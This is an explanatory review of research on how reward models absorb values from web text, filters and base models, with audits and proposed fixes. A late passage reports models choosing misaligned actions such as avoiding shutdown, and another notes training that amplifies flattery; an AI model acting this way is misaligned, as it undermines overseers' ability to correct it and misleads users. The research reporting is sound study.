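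Researchers have better evidence on fake reviews than on most other paid text. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found that Yelp's filter had flagged about 16% of restaurant reviews in the Boston area as suspicious. Restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to have flagged reviews. The 16% is an uncertain estimate of fraud because the filter presumably flags some honest reviews and misses some fake ones.

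Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) avoided this problem in *The Market for Fake Reviews* by watching sellers recruit reviewers in Facebook groups. They followed about 1,500 Amazon products. Ratings and sales rose during the recruiting. After it stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests the fake reviews had persuaded people to buy things they disliked.

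Honest reviews can mislead too, because people choose whether to write them. Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang (2006), in *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?*, had everyone in a group rate the same product. Moderate ratings were common, whereas the product's Amazon reviews clustered at the extremes, because people with mild opinions mostly hadn't written one.

Fake reviews make up a small share of a general corpus. User reviews are 1.9% of the text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, so if 16% of them were fake, fake reviews would be 0.3% of all the text. Fake reviews could still have a large effect on how a reward model scores answers about what to buy.

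### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay and colleagues provide the best current estimate of the share of web pages containing text that a language model wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026 and ran AI detectors on them. The share was about 24% in August 2026. It had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

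Detectors of machine-written text make many mistakes. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no machine-written text. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. They measured misses on text known to be machine-written. The detector caught about 72.5% of the fully machine-written English text but only 36.3% of the non-English text.

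If a detector catches a share c of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

If the detector flags 26.8% of English pages, with f = 4.5% and c = 72.5%, the true share is 32.8%, matching the published estimate for English-only pages. But the detector's success rate ranged from 66% to 100% across collections that included edited text. Using those values for c would give true shares of 36% and 23%.

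The published interval is much narrower, from 32.2% to 33.4%, because the full method adds a second detector and uses more detailed error rates. It also depends on assumptions, some of which Visokay and colleagues note probably make the estimate too low. For example, the two detectors tend to miss the same machine-written pages, but the method treats a miss by both as good evidence that a human wrote the page. The estimate for non-English pages is 17.0%, which would be too high if the detector catches more than 36.3% of machine-written text on real pages.

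Estimates for new pages are higher than for the whole web, which still includes pages written before chatbots. The marketing company Ahrefs reported in 2025 that 74% of 900,000 new pages included some AI content, but it classed only about 2.5% as purely AI-written (cited in *DeGenTWeb*, 2026). Graphite, another marketing company, estimated that about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by AI, and reported that its detector wrongly flagged around 4% of human-written articles. According to Visokay and colleagues, that share stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%.

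Machine-written text is also unevenly spread. In August 2026 it appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Small sites with few links account for almost four fifths of the growth. This makes sense if the typical user is a small business owner, such as a roofing contractor, who needs a web page but dislikes writing.

The two mathematical corpora in Fan and colleagues' experiments are probably not much affected. One uses crawls from 2019 to 2023, and even on .com domains the share had reached only 7.0% by early 2024. The other predates the fast growth that began in 2025. If a developer repeated the experiment on pages from this year, the corpus would be more affected.

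### Whose preferences a machine-written page contains

When the contractor asks a chatbot for a page about roof repairs, the contractor decides what to sell and whether to publish the page. The chatbot supplies most of the wording and makes many smaller choices, such as which risks to mention and how confident to sound. Its developer shaped those choices through training, usually with ratings from people who have never met the contractor or the customers.

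A reward model trained on this page therefore learns partly from human ratings, even though its developer collected none. The raters' preferences shaped a chatbot's writing, which then appeared on the page. So web text is not a fully separate source of preferences from paid raters, and it becomes less separate as the machine-written share grows.

Machine-written text also gives a few companies a lot of weight. Suppose 2% of human-written answers to a health question and 30% of machine-written ones open by praising the question. If machines write 24% of the answers, 8.7% of all answers open with praise, and machines wrote more than four fifths of those. Under the likelihood reward with a temperature of 1, the habit's score rises by log(8.7/2), about 1.5, even though no human writer has changed their style.

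The contractor may still have exercised some judgment. Someone who asks for three drafts and keeps the best one has compared responses to the same prompt, which most web authors don't do, but the page contains only the draft they kept.

### How quality filters choose

Dataset builders discard most of what a crawler collects, and their idea of good writing affects what they keep. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The filter's scores didn't track the factual reliability of news sources or whether books had won literary awards.

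Simple word lists can do similar damage. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words had removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. In *AboutMe*, Li Lucy and colleagues (2024) used 10.3 million website authors' descriptions of themselves to test ten filters. Some quality filters filtered largely by topic, and some language filters missed English text from particular parts of the world.

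Current filters use language models more directly. For FineWeb-Edu, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the educational value of 450,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, reports that keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed about 92% of the original text.

DCLM's filter instead looks for pages that resemble its examples of good text. The examples are instruction-following data, mostly conversations with GPT-4, and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Reddit users' votes and the ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 therefore influence which pages count as good.

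These filters cut the four promotional types in the table from 18.8% of the text to 8.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 5.1% with DCLM. FineWeb-Edu also cuts user reviews by about 90%, and pages about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% to 1.3%. A reward model trained on the filtered text would learn from less advertising, but also from less of what people write about the personal problems they now bring to chatbots.

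Builders usually judge a filter by how well language models trained on its output do on benchmarks, so "quality" depends on the benchmark. Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mix of topics for two benchmarks. The best mix for a test of academic knowledge had 26.3% science and technology and 1.1% home and hobbies. The best mix for a test of everyday common sense had 2.3% science and technology and 16.5% home and hobbies. They also trained a model on randomly chosen pages in the same proportions of topics and types that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces. This gave 84% of the filter's average benefit, so most of what looked like selection for better pages was selection for certain kinds of page. The figure for another filter, DCLM, was 35%.

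### The making of FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath

Both corpora that Fan and colleagues trained on had gone through several rounds of scoring, although the researchers call the data raw text and say their method learns from "uncurated web documents".

Han, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *InfiMM-WebMath-40B*, began with about 122 billion pages and kept the 57.2 billion in English or Chinese. They trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like those in an earlier mathematical corpus and used it to cut the set to 9.5 billion. Removing duplicates and applying a few rules reduced this to 3.8 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then scored about a million of these pages from 0 to 10 for their value in teaching mathematics. Pages scoring at least 6 became the positive examples for a second classifier, which selected the final 24 million pages, about one in 5,000 of the original pages.

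The second classifier accepted only 72% of a collection of geometry problems, all of which it should have accepted. Han and colleagues also tried a classifier built from a language model, but it tended to choose long pages, averaging 2,500 tokens compared with 1,700 for the simpler classifier. Training on those pages gave worse results on school mathematics problems.

The Hugging Face team that built FineMath wanted more worked solutions and fewer research papers. A Llama model first scored pages on a three-point scale, which helped the team find websites with useful mathematics (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025, *SmolLM2*). According to Hugging Face's *FineMath* documentation, the first version did worse than an existing corpus, partly because an earlier filter had removed every page containing a curly bracket, a character common in mathematical notation.

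The team then collected 7.1 billion pages from the promising sites and scored a sample on a five-point scale. A page earned its fourth point if it suited students up to early university level and contained clear deductions and step-by-step solutions, like a textbook chapter or tutorial. The fifth point was for outstanding teaching value, with very detailed, easy explanations. Hugging Face's *FineMath classifier* was trained on a million such scores and then used to grade all the pages. Removing duplicates and non-English pages left 6.7 million pages with at least 4 points, fewer than one in a thousand of those collected.

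Ben Allal and colleagues ran the same classifier on InfiMM-WebMath and kept the 6.3 million pages that scored at least 4. Fan and colleagues trained on both high-scoring subsets and got better results with FineMath. Since both subsets had passed the same final cut, the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of websites.

Both models and people had therefore judged the text before the "unlabelled" stage. The scores came from a language model that Meta had trained partly on human preference ratings. People at Hugging Face wrote the scoring instructions, which are in effect a short description of a good mathematics page. The criteria include full working at a suitable level, which the student with homework would want on reflection, but they don't explicitly include whether the answer is correct.

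Also, not every page that passed met the instructions. The text of the page about the height of a room contains no working.

### What a filter does to each score

The training objective determines whether a filter that prefers full working produces a reward model with the same preference. Suppose a filter keeps a response y with probability k(y), whatever the prompt. After filtering, the frequency of y following a given prompt x is proportional to p(y | x) k(y), and its frequency in the whole corpus is proportional to p(y) k(y). The association score uses the ratio of the two, so k(y) cancels and the filter changes the score only by a term that depends on the prompt. The likelihood reward doesn't use this ratio, so the filter adds log k(y) to the reward for each response.

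For example, suppose that before filtering, 80% of continuations of a homework problem give the bare answer and 20% give the full working. If the filter keeps full working ten times as often as the bare answer, the odds in favour of full working rise from 1:4 to 10:4. Under the likelihood reward at a temperature of 1, the chance that full working beats the bare answer rises from 20% to 71%, while under the ideal association score that chance doesn't change.

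Real filters don't fit this assumption exactly. The FineMath classifier scores a whole page, so it may accept a short answer after a request for a definition and reject the same kind of answer after a hard problem. Because that preference depends on the prompt, it doesn't cancel. A filter can also remove some kinds of text completely, and the reward model then has to score them without having seen examples in training. Still, the calculation suggests that the filter's preference for certain kinds of explanation influenced Fan and colleagues' reward models less than its selection of subjects did.

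### Motive and worth

A writer's reason for publishing a text is weak evidence of how good it is. Public health services pay people to write advice about back pain, and much of it is excellent. A manufacturer writes a manual to help sell its drills, but the manual is probably the best guide to changing the drill bit. An unpaid blogger can sincerely recommend a useless supplement. Penalising all paid text would make a reward model undervalue a lot of careful writing, including most professional journalism.

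Payment matters more when the writer gains from a choice that leaves the reader worse off. An affiliate reviewer and a reader both benefit from an accurate description of a blender's size, but their interests may differ over whether the reader needs a new blender, since the reviewer earns nothing by recommending the old one. Counting affiliate pages doesn't separate content where their interests align from content where they may differ, and the two often appear in the same paragraph.

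### From shares of text to a learned reward

The mix of text in a corpus puts some limits on what a reward model could have learned from it. If user reviews are 0.2% of the training text, little of that text shows what buyers say after a purchase. FineMath contains hardly any advice about relationships, so how a reward model trained on it scores such advice depends mainly on its base model or on generalisation.

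The shares are much less useful for predicting how a reward model will rank two particular answers, because the ranking depends on the web text that follows the prompt. Product pages could make up most of the text after a question about which blender to buy and almost none of the text after a question about grief.

Fan and colleagues' training samples are public on Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page. A few people could, at little expense, read several hundred passages and record who published each one, how the site earns money and whether its explanation is sound.

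A more direct test would train reward models on mixtures with different shares of product pages, then check whether their scores shift towards the answers that earn sellers money or the ones that buyers endorse a month later. Wettig and colleagues used a similar design to find their best mixes. They trained 512 small language models on different mixtures of pages, then fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture. On mixtures not used to fit the formula, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at about 0.9.

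## Audits of the values in finished reward models

Developers seldom publish all the text they use to train a base model, but anyone who can run a finished reward model can measure which answers it scores highly. Several research groups have done this, and one traced some of its findings back to the base models.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a method called exhaustive token search. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The method ranks every possible one-token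 answer, so the results don't depend on which answers a researcher thought to try.

Two of the ten models came from one developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36, "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28. By the Bradley–Terry formula, "freedom" would be preferred to "LOVE" 53% of the time and to "love" 75% of the time. Capitalising "love" changed the score more than replacing "LOVE" with "freedom", which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single token.

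The reward models' rankings matched people's choices only moderately. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users had compared pairs of items from Wikipedia 1.8 million times, answering the question "Which do you rank higher?" For two items picked at random, a typical reward model agreed with the users' order about 64% of the time, while two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. The users ranked the universe first, whereas five of the reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first. This is a weak test of whether the models match people's considered preferences, because the users were volunteers answering an ambiguous question and nobody asked them to think it over.

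### Agency and communion

A ranking of 128,000 tokens is hard to interpret, so *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) groups words using two dictionaries that psychologists built and validated for analysing text. One lists agency words, which concern a person's own goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

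The same ten reward models scored answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values.

The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, a randomly picked Llama-based ranking of agency words would be higher than a Gemma-based one about 61% of the time. The difference is relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

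The results from the second dictionary are harder to interpret. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the result for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words highly in both cases may just favour those words. Word frequency may explain this, since the 2025 paper found that common words tended to get higher scores. In eight of the ten models, this held even when the question asked for the worst thing ever, after allowing for the words' emotional tone.

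The ten models are also an uneven sample. Only four were built on Gemma, and three of those had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. In the 2025 data, the base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens, but it added little once the analysis controlled for their positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. An audit of published models can't fully separate these influences, so the argument depends heavily on the experiments that followed.

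### Tracing the gap to the base models

Christian and colleagues first looked at the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, give to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pretrained versions, which the developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, showed the same difference. This is the most important result here for unrated text because the difference existed before the usual stage of human feedback.

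They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose a developer trains a model π₁ to raise a reward r, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from π₁. The ideal result is a model π₂ for which

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where x is the prompt and y the response. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Under mild conditions, this works for any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The likelihood reward uses the probabilities of one model, whereas this ratio cancels everything that the two models have in common. If both corpora contained the same sales copy in the same places, the ratio would show no trace of it.

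The plain ratio gives too much weight to rare tokens. If a scrap of code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, its log ratio is 6.9. A word that goes from 10% to 40% gets only 1.4, although only the word makes a visible difference to what the models write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability:

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

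where p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second. The word now scores 0.35 and the scrap of code practically nothing. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition". When they compared the copy with the original, using the prompt format from training, those ten words came out on top.

In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token and "Love" was the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with three Gemma models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and seven Llama models, which had 1 to 70 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 Gemma-Llama pairings, and the gap mostly grew with the size of either model.

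The 21 pairings are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because models in the same family share a developer and presumably much of their training data. The pairings also used a single prompt and instruction-tuned models. Still, the gap holds across a range of model sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

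Training on human ratings might remove a difference that comes from pretraining. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training, as the models moved towards each other, and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

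They also trained on subsets of a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and closing most of it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more. The 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference fall well short of that. But the most heavily trained reward models use far more, such as the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, and the experiments don't cover that scale.

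Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs isn't always enough. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. According to the paper's main text, it still differed from both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models after 100,000 pairs, although the appendix mentions only the gap to Llama. A published pair of reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text. This may also have preserved its values, so an ordinary reward model might need less data.

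Murthy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. Their models had to choose what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across. They followed eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. These value weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The feedback shifted them, but models that started from Qwen still differed from those that started from Llama at the end. Both starting models were instruction-tuned, so part of what they retained may have come from earlier human feedback.

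These findings matter for continuation training because it too starts from a base model. One pass through Fan and colleagues' mathematical text gives around 220,000 pairs, more than Christian and colleagues used in their own runs. But pages of mathematics rarely concern love or freedom, so those pairs would probably change a base model's values less than the same number of human comparisons. Running the token search on the web-trained reward models would be an easy way to check.

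### Comparing reward models with opinion surveys

Researchers have used opinion polls to study where models stand on questions that divide people, such as abortion or respect for authority, which one-word answers don't reveal. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys to compare the opinions of language models with those of groups of Americans. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) note in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that this work found the models' opinions disproportionately resembled those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people.

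*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the same idea to seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Elle converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100, then measured how far these were from the percentages of a group's members who gave each answer.

Suppose the possible answers are "a lot", "some" and "none". A group's answers split 50, 30 and 20%, and the reward model's scores translate into 20, 30 and 50%. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving answers by an average of 0.6 steps, out of a maximum of 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.7.

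The reward models' alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. On OpinionQA, the rankings of which groups each model was closest to were mostly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, in contrast to the earlier result for language models.

The measure may partly explain this contrast. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have shares of one third each, and its alignment with the group in the example would be 0.85, higher than that of the model whose scores differ. Models with nearly flat scores would also appear closest to the most divided groups, so their results would point to the same groups. Comparing only the order of the answers would reduce this problem. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does something similar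 by checking whether a reward model for one country ranks survey answers as people there do.

Elle also described a group in the prompt, but this did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Prompts had a much larger effect on the likelihood reward in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because ordinary reward models have had less training in following instructions. Most of the seven models date from 2023, so newer ones may respond differently.

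*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models with pairs of full responses. GPT-4o wrote each pair to take opposite sides on an item from the World Values Survey, such as the importance of God. Two of the six models were trained reward models, and four were language models acting as judges. All six leaned secular, favouring responses that gave less importance to God, national pride and authority. They also leaned moderately towards self-expression over economic and physical security. Of about 94,000 people in the survey, 29% combine secular and self-expression values, while 41% hold the opposite combination.

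Because models built by different companies share this lean, it is the kind of value that the log ratio between two base models would cancel. It could come from their shared web text, but it could equally come from similar rating instructions. The models also gave a lot of weight to style. When a user's values favoured one response and the user's preferred style favoured the other, the models chose the style match about 33 percentage points more often than the values match.

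### How stable the answers are

A model's position in such a survey means little if slightly rewording the instructions changes it. Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve language models ten survey questions, using 30 versions of the instructions and repeated runs. For each model and question, they added the spread caused by wording to the spread between repeated runs, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations (42%), meaning that this noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model as far on a map of cultural values as some countries are from each other.

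All ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half. The broad lean therefore seems real, but claims that a model resembles one country more than a neighbouring one usually aren't justified. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found significant problems with survey-based tests, which assume that a model's cultural alignment is stable, that its views on a few issues predict its views on others, and that prompts can reliably make it represent a culture.

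A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, which removes one source of noise, but its scores still depend on wording. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested a leading reward model on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The model scored the acceptable action higher in 39% of pairs under one prompt and in 99.6% under another that told it what to look for. An auditor who used only the first prompt might have concluded that the model had terrible moral judgment.

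The audit of 27 models also shows why a single score for social bias can mislead. The leading models preferred responses that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred stereotypical ones about gender and profession, and these opposite preferences partly cancel in an average. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

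Christian and colleagues' results hold up across 54 prompts, but every prompt is a request to name the best or worst thing in one word. The results therefore don't show what the same reward models would score highly in a paragraph of advice to someone deciding whether to move closer to their parents.

### From the base model to the people who wrote its text

The audits give good evidence that part of what a reward model favours was already in its base model, but they don't show which writers that part came from. "Freedom" might be a likely answer for Llama because of political essays, song lyrics or advertisements. The companies behind Llama and Gemma also filter and mix their data differently, so the gap between the models may reflect the choices of a few engineers as much as those of millions of writers. A high score for "love" also doesn't show whether the people who wrote about it had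 thought hard about it, were newly infatuated or were selling something.

Some researchers have started to trace what a model learns back to particular texts. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare. They trained a small Llama model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers' edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, as expected by chance.

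This shows that the tracing works, but not that the volunteers changed any chatbot's values. Their passages made up half of the training text but would be a tiny fraction of a real corpus. The comparison passages weren't about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect. The study measured how well the model predicted text, not which answers it preferred. One of the researchers also belongs to the volunteers' group.

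Another approach, used in *DebugLM* (2026), is to tag the training data by source in advance so that the model can identify where a response came from. A Llama model trained this way identified the correct dataset out of five about 96% of the time. The datasets covered quite different subjects, such as medical conversations and hazardous knowledge, so they were much easier to tell apart than a sincere review and a paid one.

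To find out whose preferences a base model passes on, researchers would have to intervene before pretraining. They could choose a subject where money matters, such as personal finance, and train several small base models on corpora that differ in one respect. One corpus might replace pages that earn commission with the same amount of unpaid writing on the same subjects. Each version would need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

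The next step would be to turn every base model into a reward model in the same way and have them all score the same pairs of answers. Researchers could then compare the scores with publishers' earnings and with people's first and later choices, as in the proposed experiment on advice pages. PRISM offers a partial model for collecting these judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) explains that PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy before they rated any responses, so researchers can check whether people reward what they said they wanted. It also matters to collect later choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people consistently preferred models trained on PRISM's ratings, but warns that this training amplifies traits such as flattery, which may not serve users over months or years.

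If removing the commission-earning pages lowered the scores of answers that make money for publishers, and brought the scores closer to people's later choices, the original reward model must have learned some producer incentives. If the scores moved closer only to people's first choices, the pages had instead been moving scores away from what people choose on impulse. If nothing changed, the pages might not matter, or the models might be too small to show their effect. Model size is a concern because the gap between "freedom" and "love" mostly grew with it, and training large models from scratch many times would be very expensive.

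## Ways to bring a pretrained reward model closer to considered values

Developers who want a pretrained reward model to track considered preferences can train it on different text, build different comparisons or add human ratings. Some researchers would instead stop treating preferences as the target. None of the experiments described here compares a reward model's scores with what people endorse after reflection, so the evidence is indirect.

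### Keeping only some of the text

A developer could select text by borrowing Bernheim and Rangel's approach, treating each page as a choice that somebody made under some condition and discarding pages where there is evidence of a mistake. The developer might also discard pages written to sell something, and labels for this already exist. *propella-1* (2026) describes a system that annotates web documents in bulk and grades their commercial bias on five levels. A company blog with useful information is graded "moderate", and a sales page "pure marketing".

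Suppose someone asks whether to take a supplement for a sore knee, and three kinds of page answer the question. The numbers are invented.

| Who wrote the page | Advice | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public health services | Try exercises first | 20% |
| Sellers | Take the supplement | 50% |
| Forum users | Take the supplement | 30% |

Suppose also that each piece of advice has one standard wording, and that two thirds of the forum users cite the words "clinically tested" on the label as their reason, taking them to mean that the tests succeeded. When all the text is included, the likelihood reward at a temperature of 1 gives "take the supplement" an 80% chance of beating "try exercises first". Removing the sellers' pages lowers the chance to 60%, and also removing the posts that misread the label lowers it to 33%.

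The forum users who misread the label made something like what economists call a mistake, although their posts don't show that they would choose differently if they understood it. The sellers didn't misread the label, and their pages are good evidence of what sellers want. The developer would drop those pages because it cares about the person with the sore knee. But a public health service isn't that person either, so keeping its page requires a further judgment that the service can be trusted to choose on the reader's behalf.

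The same filter might have no effect on continuation training. If sellers wrote the same proportion of the "take the supplement" texts everywhere in the corpus, the filter's effect cancels out of the ideal association score. A developer could instead use the sellers' pages as rejected texts, which would lower their scores. But the reward model might then learn to recognise a sales style and give high scores to bad recommendations written in plain prose.

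### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an analyst can't work out from the idea of a preference which conditions are ancillary or how much information is enough. The analyst also needs a view about what is good for people. In the knee example, a supplement enthusiast could say that the health service is the biased party, because exercises cost it less than treatment.

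A filter also gives power to whoever controls it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe can equally be used for censorship. They cite reports that Chinese companies remove politically "problematic" text before training, and research in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government had already influenced the text available in that language. Such filters are hard to undo because a model can't easily supply facts missing from its training text. Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue, alongside competing models and better audits.

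Bernheim's requirement of separate evidence of a misunderstanding would stop a filter's owner from excluding a page just because they dislike its conclusion. But few web pages contain such evidence. A more practical safeguard might be to train several reward models on text selected by people who disagree with each other, and rely on a ranking only when all the models produce it. Many pairs would then stay unranked, as they do under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. The extra training would take little compute at the scale of Fan and colleagues' experiments.

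### Removing text and adding judgments

Several teams have changed the text that language models are pretrained on. Their results are relevant to reward models, which keep some of the values of their base models.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared discarding bad text with labelling it. They trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid offensive language, avoid leaking personal information and write Python code in the standard style. An automatic scorer graded each sentence or line. The best method overall was to keep all the text, put a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, and then prompt the model with the "good" marker. This cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding bad text also reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method,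 as measured by how far the model's predictions were from a much larger model's.

Removing text can even backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. They then gave every model safety training, followed by ordinary training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

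| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% |
| With unsafe pages rewritten to explain their risks | 33.6% |
| Also with refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Also with articles on why the acts are harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think that the model trained only on the safest pages did worse because its training data contained no unsafe material, so it hadn't learned how to respond to it. The narrower range of subjects in that data may also have hurt its performance.

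Filtering did help in a larger experiment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do when a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, offered an advantage. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these test questions, but the figures were similar on questions without matching documents, at 40%, 22% and 6%.

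In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added judgments about the text to the training data. A language model read part of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, following a written constitution. The researchers inserted these reflections into about 10% of the training documents. Although the reflections added only 0.55% to the text, the resulting models ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, while models trained without them ranked learning and creativity highest. A model trained without the harmful documents also ranked learning and creativity highest.

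The two teams got different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added late made models harder to trick into harmful answers but didn't change their value priorities. The difference may come from the tests, since learning how AI assistants should behave could be easier than learning which value should take priority in an unfamiliar dilemma.

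In most of these comparisons, adding explicit judgments to the text did more than removing pages. One exception was the Python task in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, where filtering worked best for keeping code to the standard style. In the newer experiments, language models wrote the judgments under researchers' instructions, so the trained model gets values that somebody chose for it rather than the considered preferences of the people who wrote the web. That could still be worthwhile, because critics can read and dispute a constitution, but nobody can read the whole corpus. Minder and colleagues have released their models, so others could turn them into reward models and check whether the new priorities carry over.

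### Comparisons that isolate one quality

An ordinary preference label doesn't show which quality led to the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal score as a weighted sum of a response's qualities. Suppose the only qualities are accuracy and length, and in every pair the chosen response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. A reward model that gives accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0 fits exactly as well as one that gives accuracy 0 and length 2. Pairs that differ only in accuracy would distinguish the two models.

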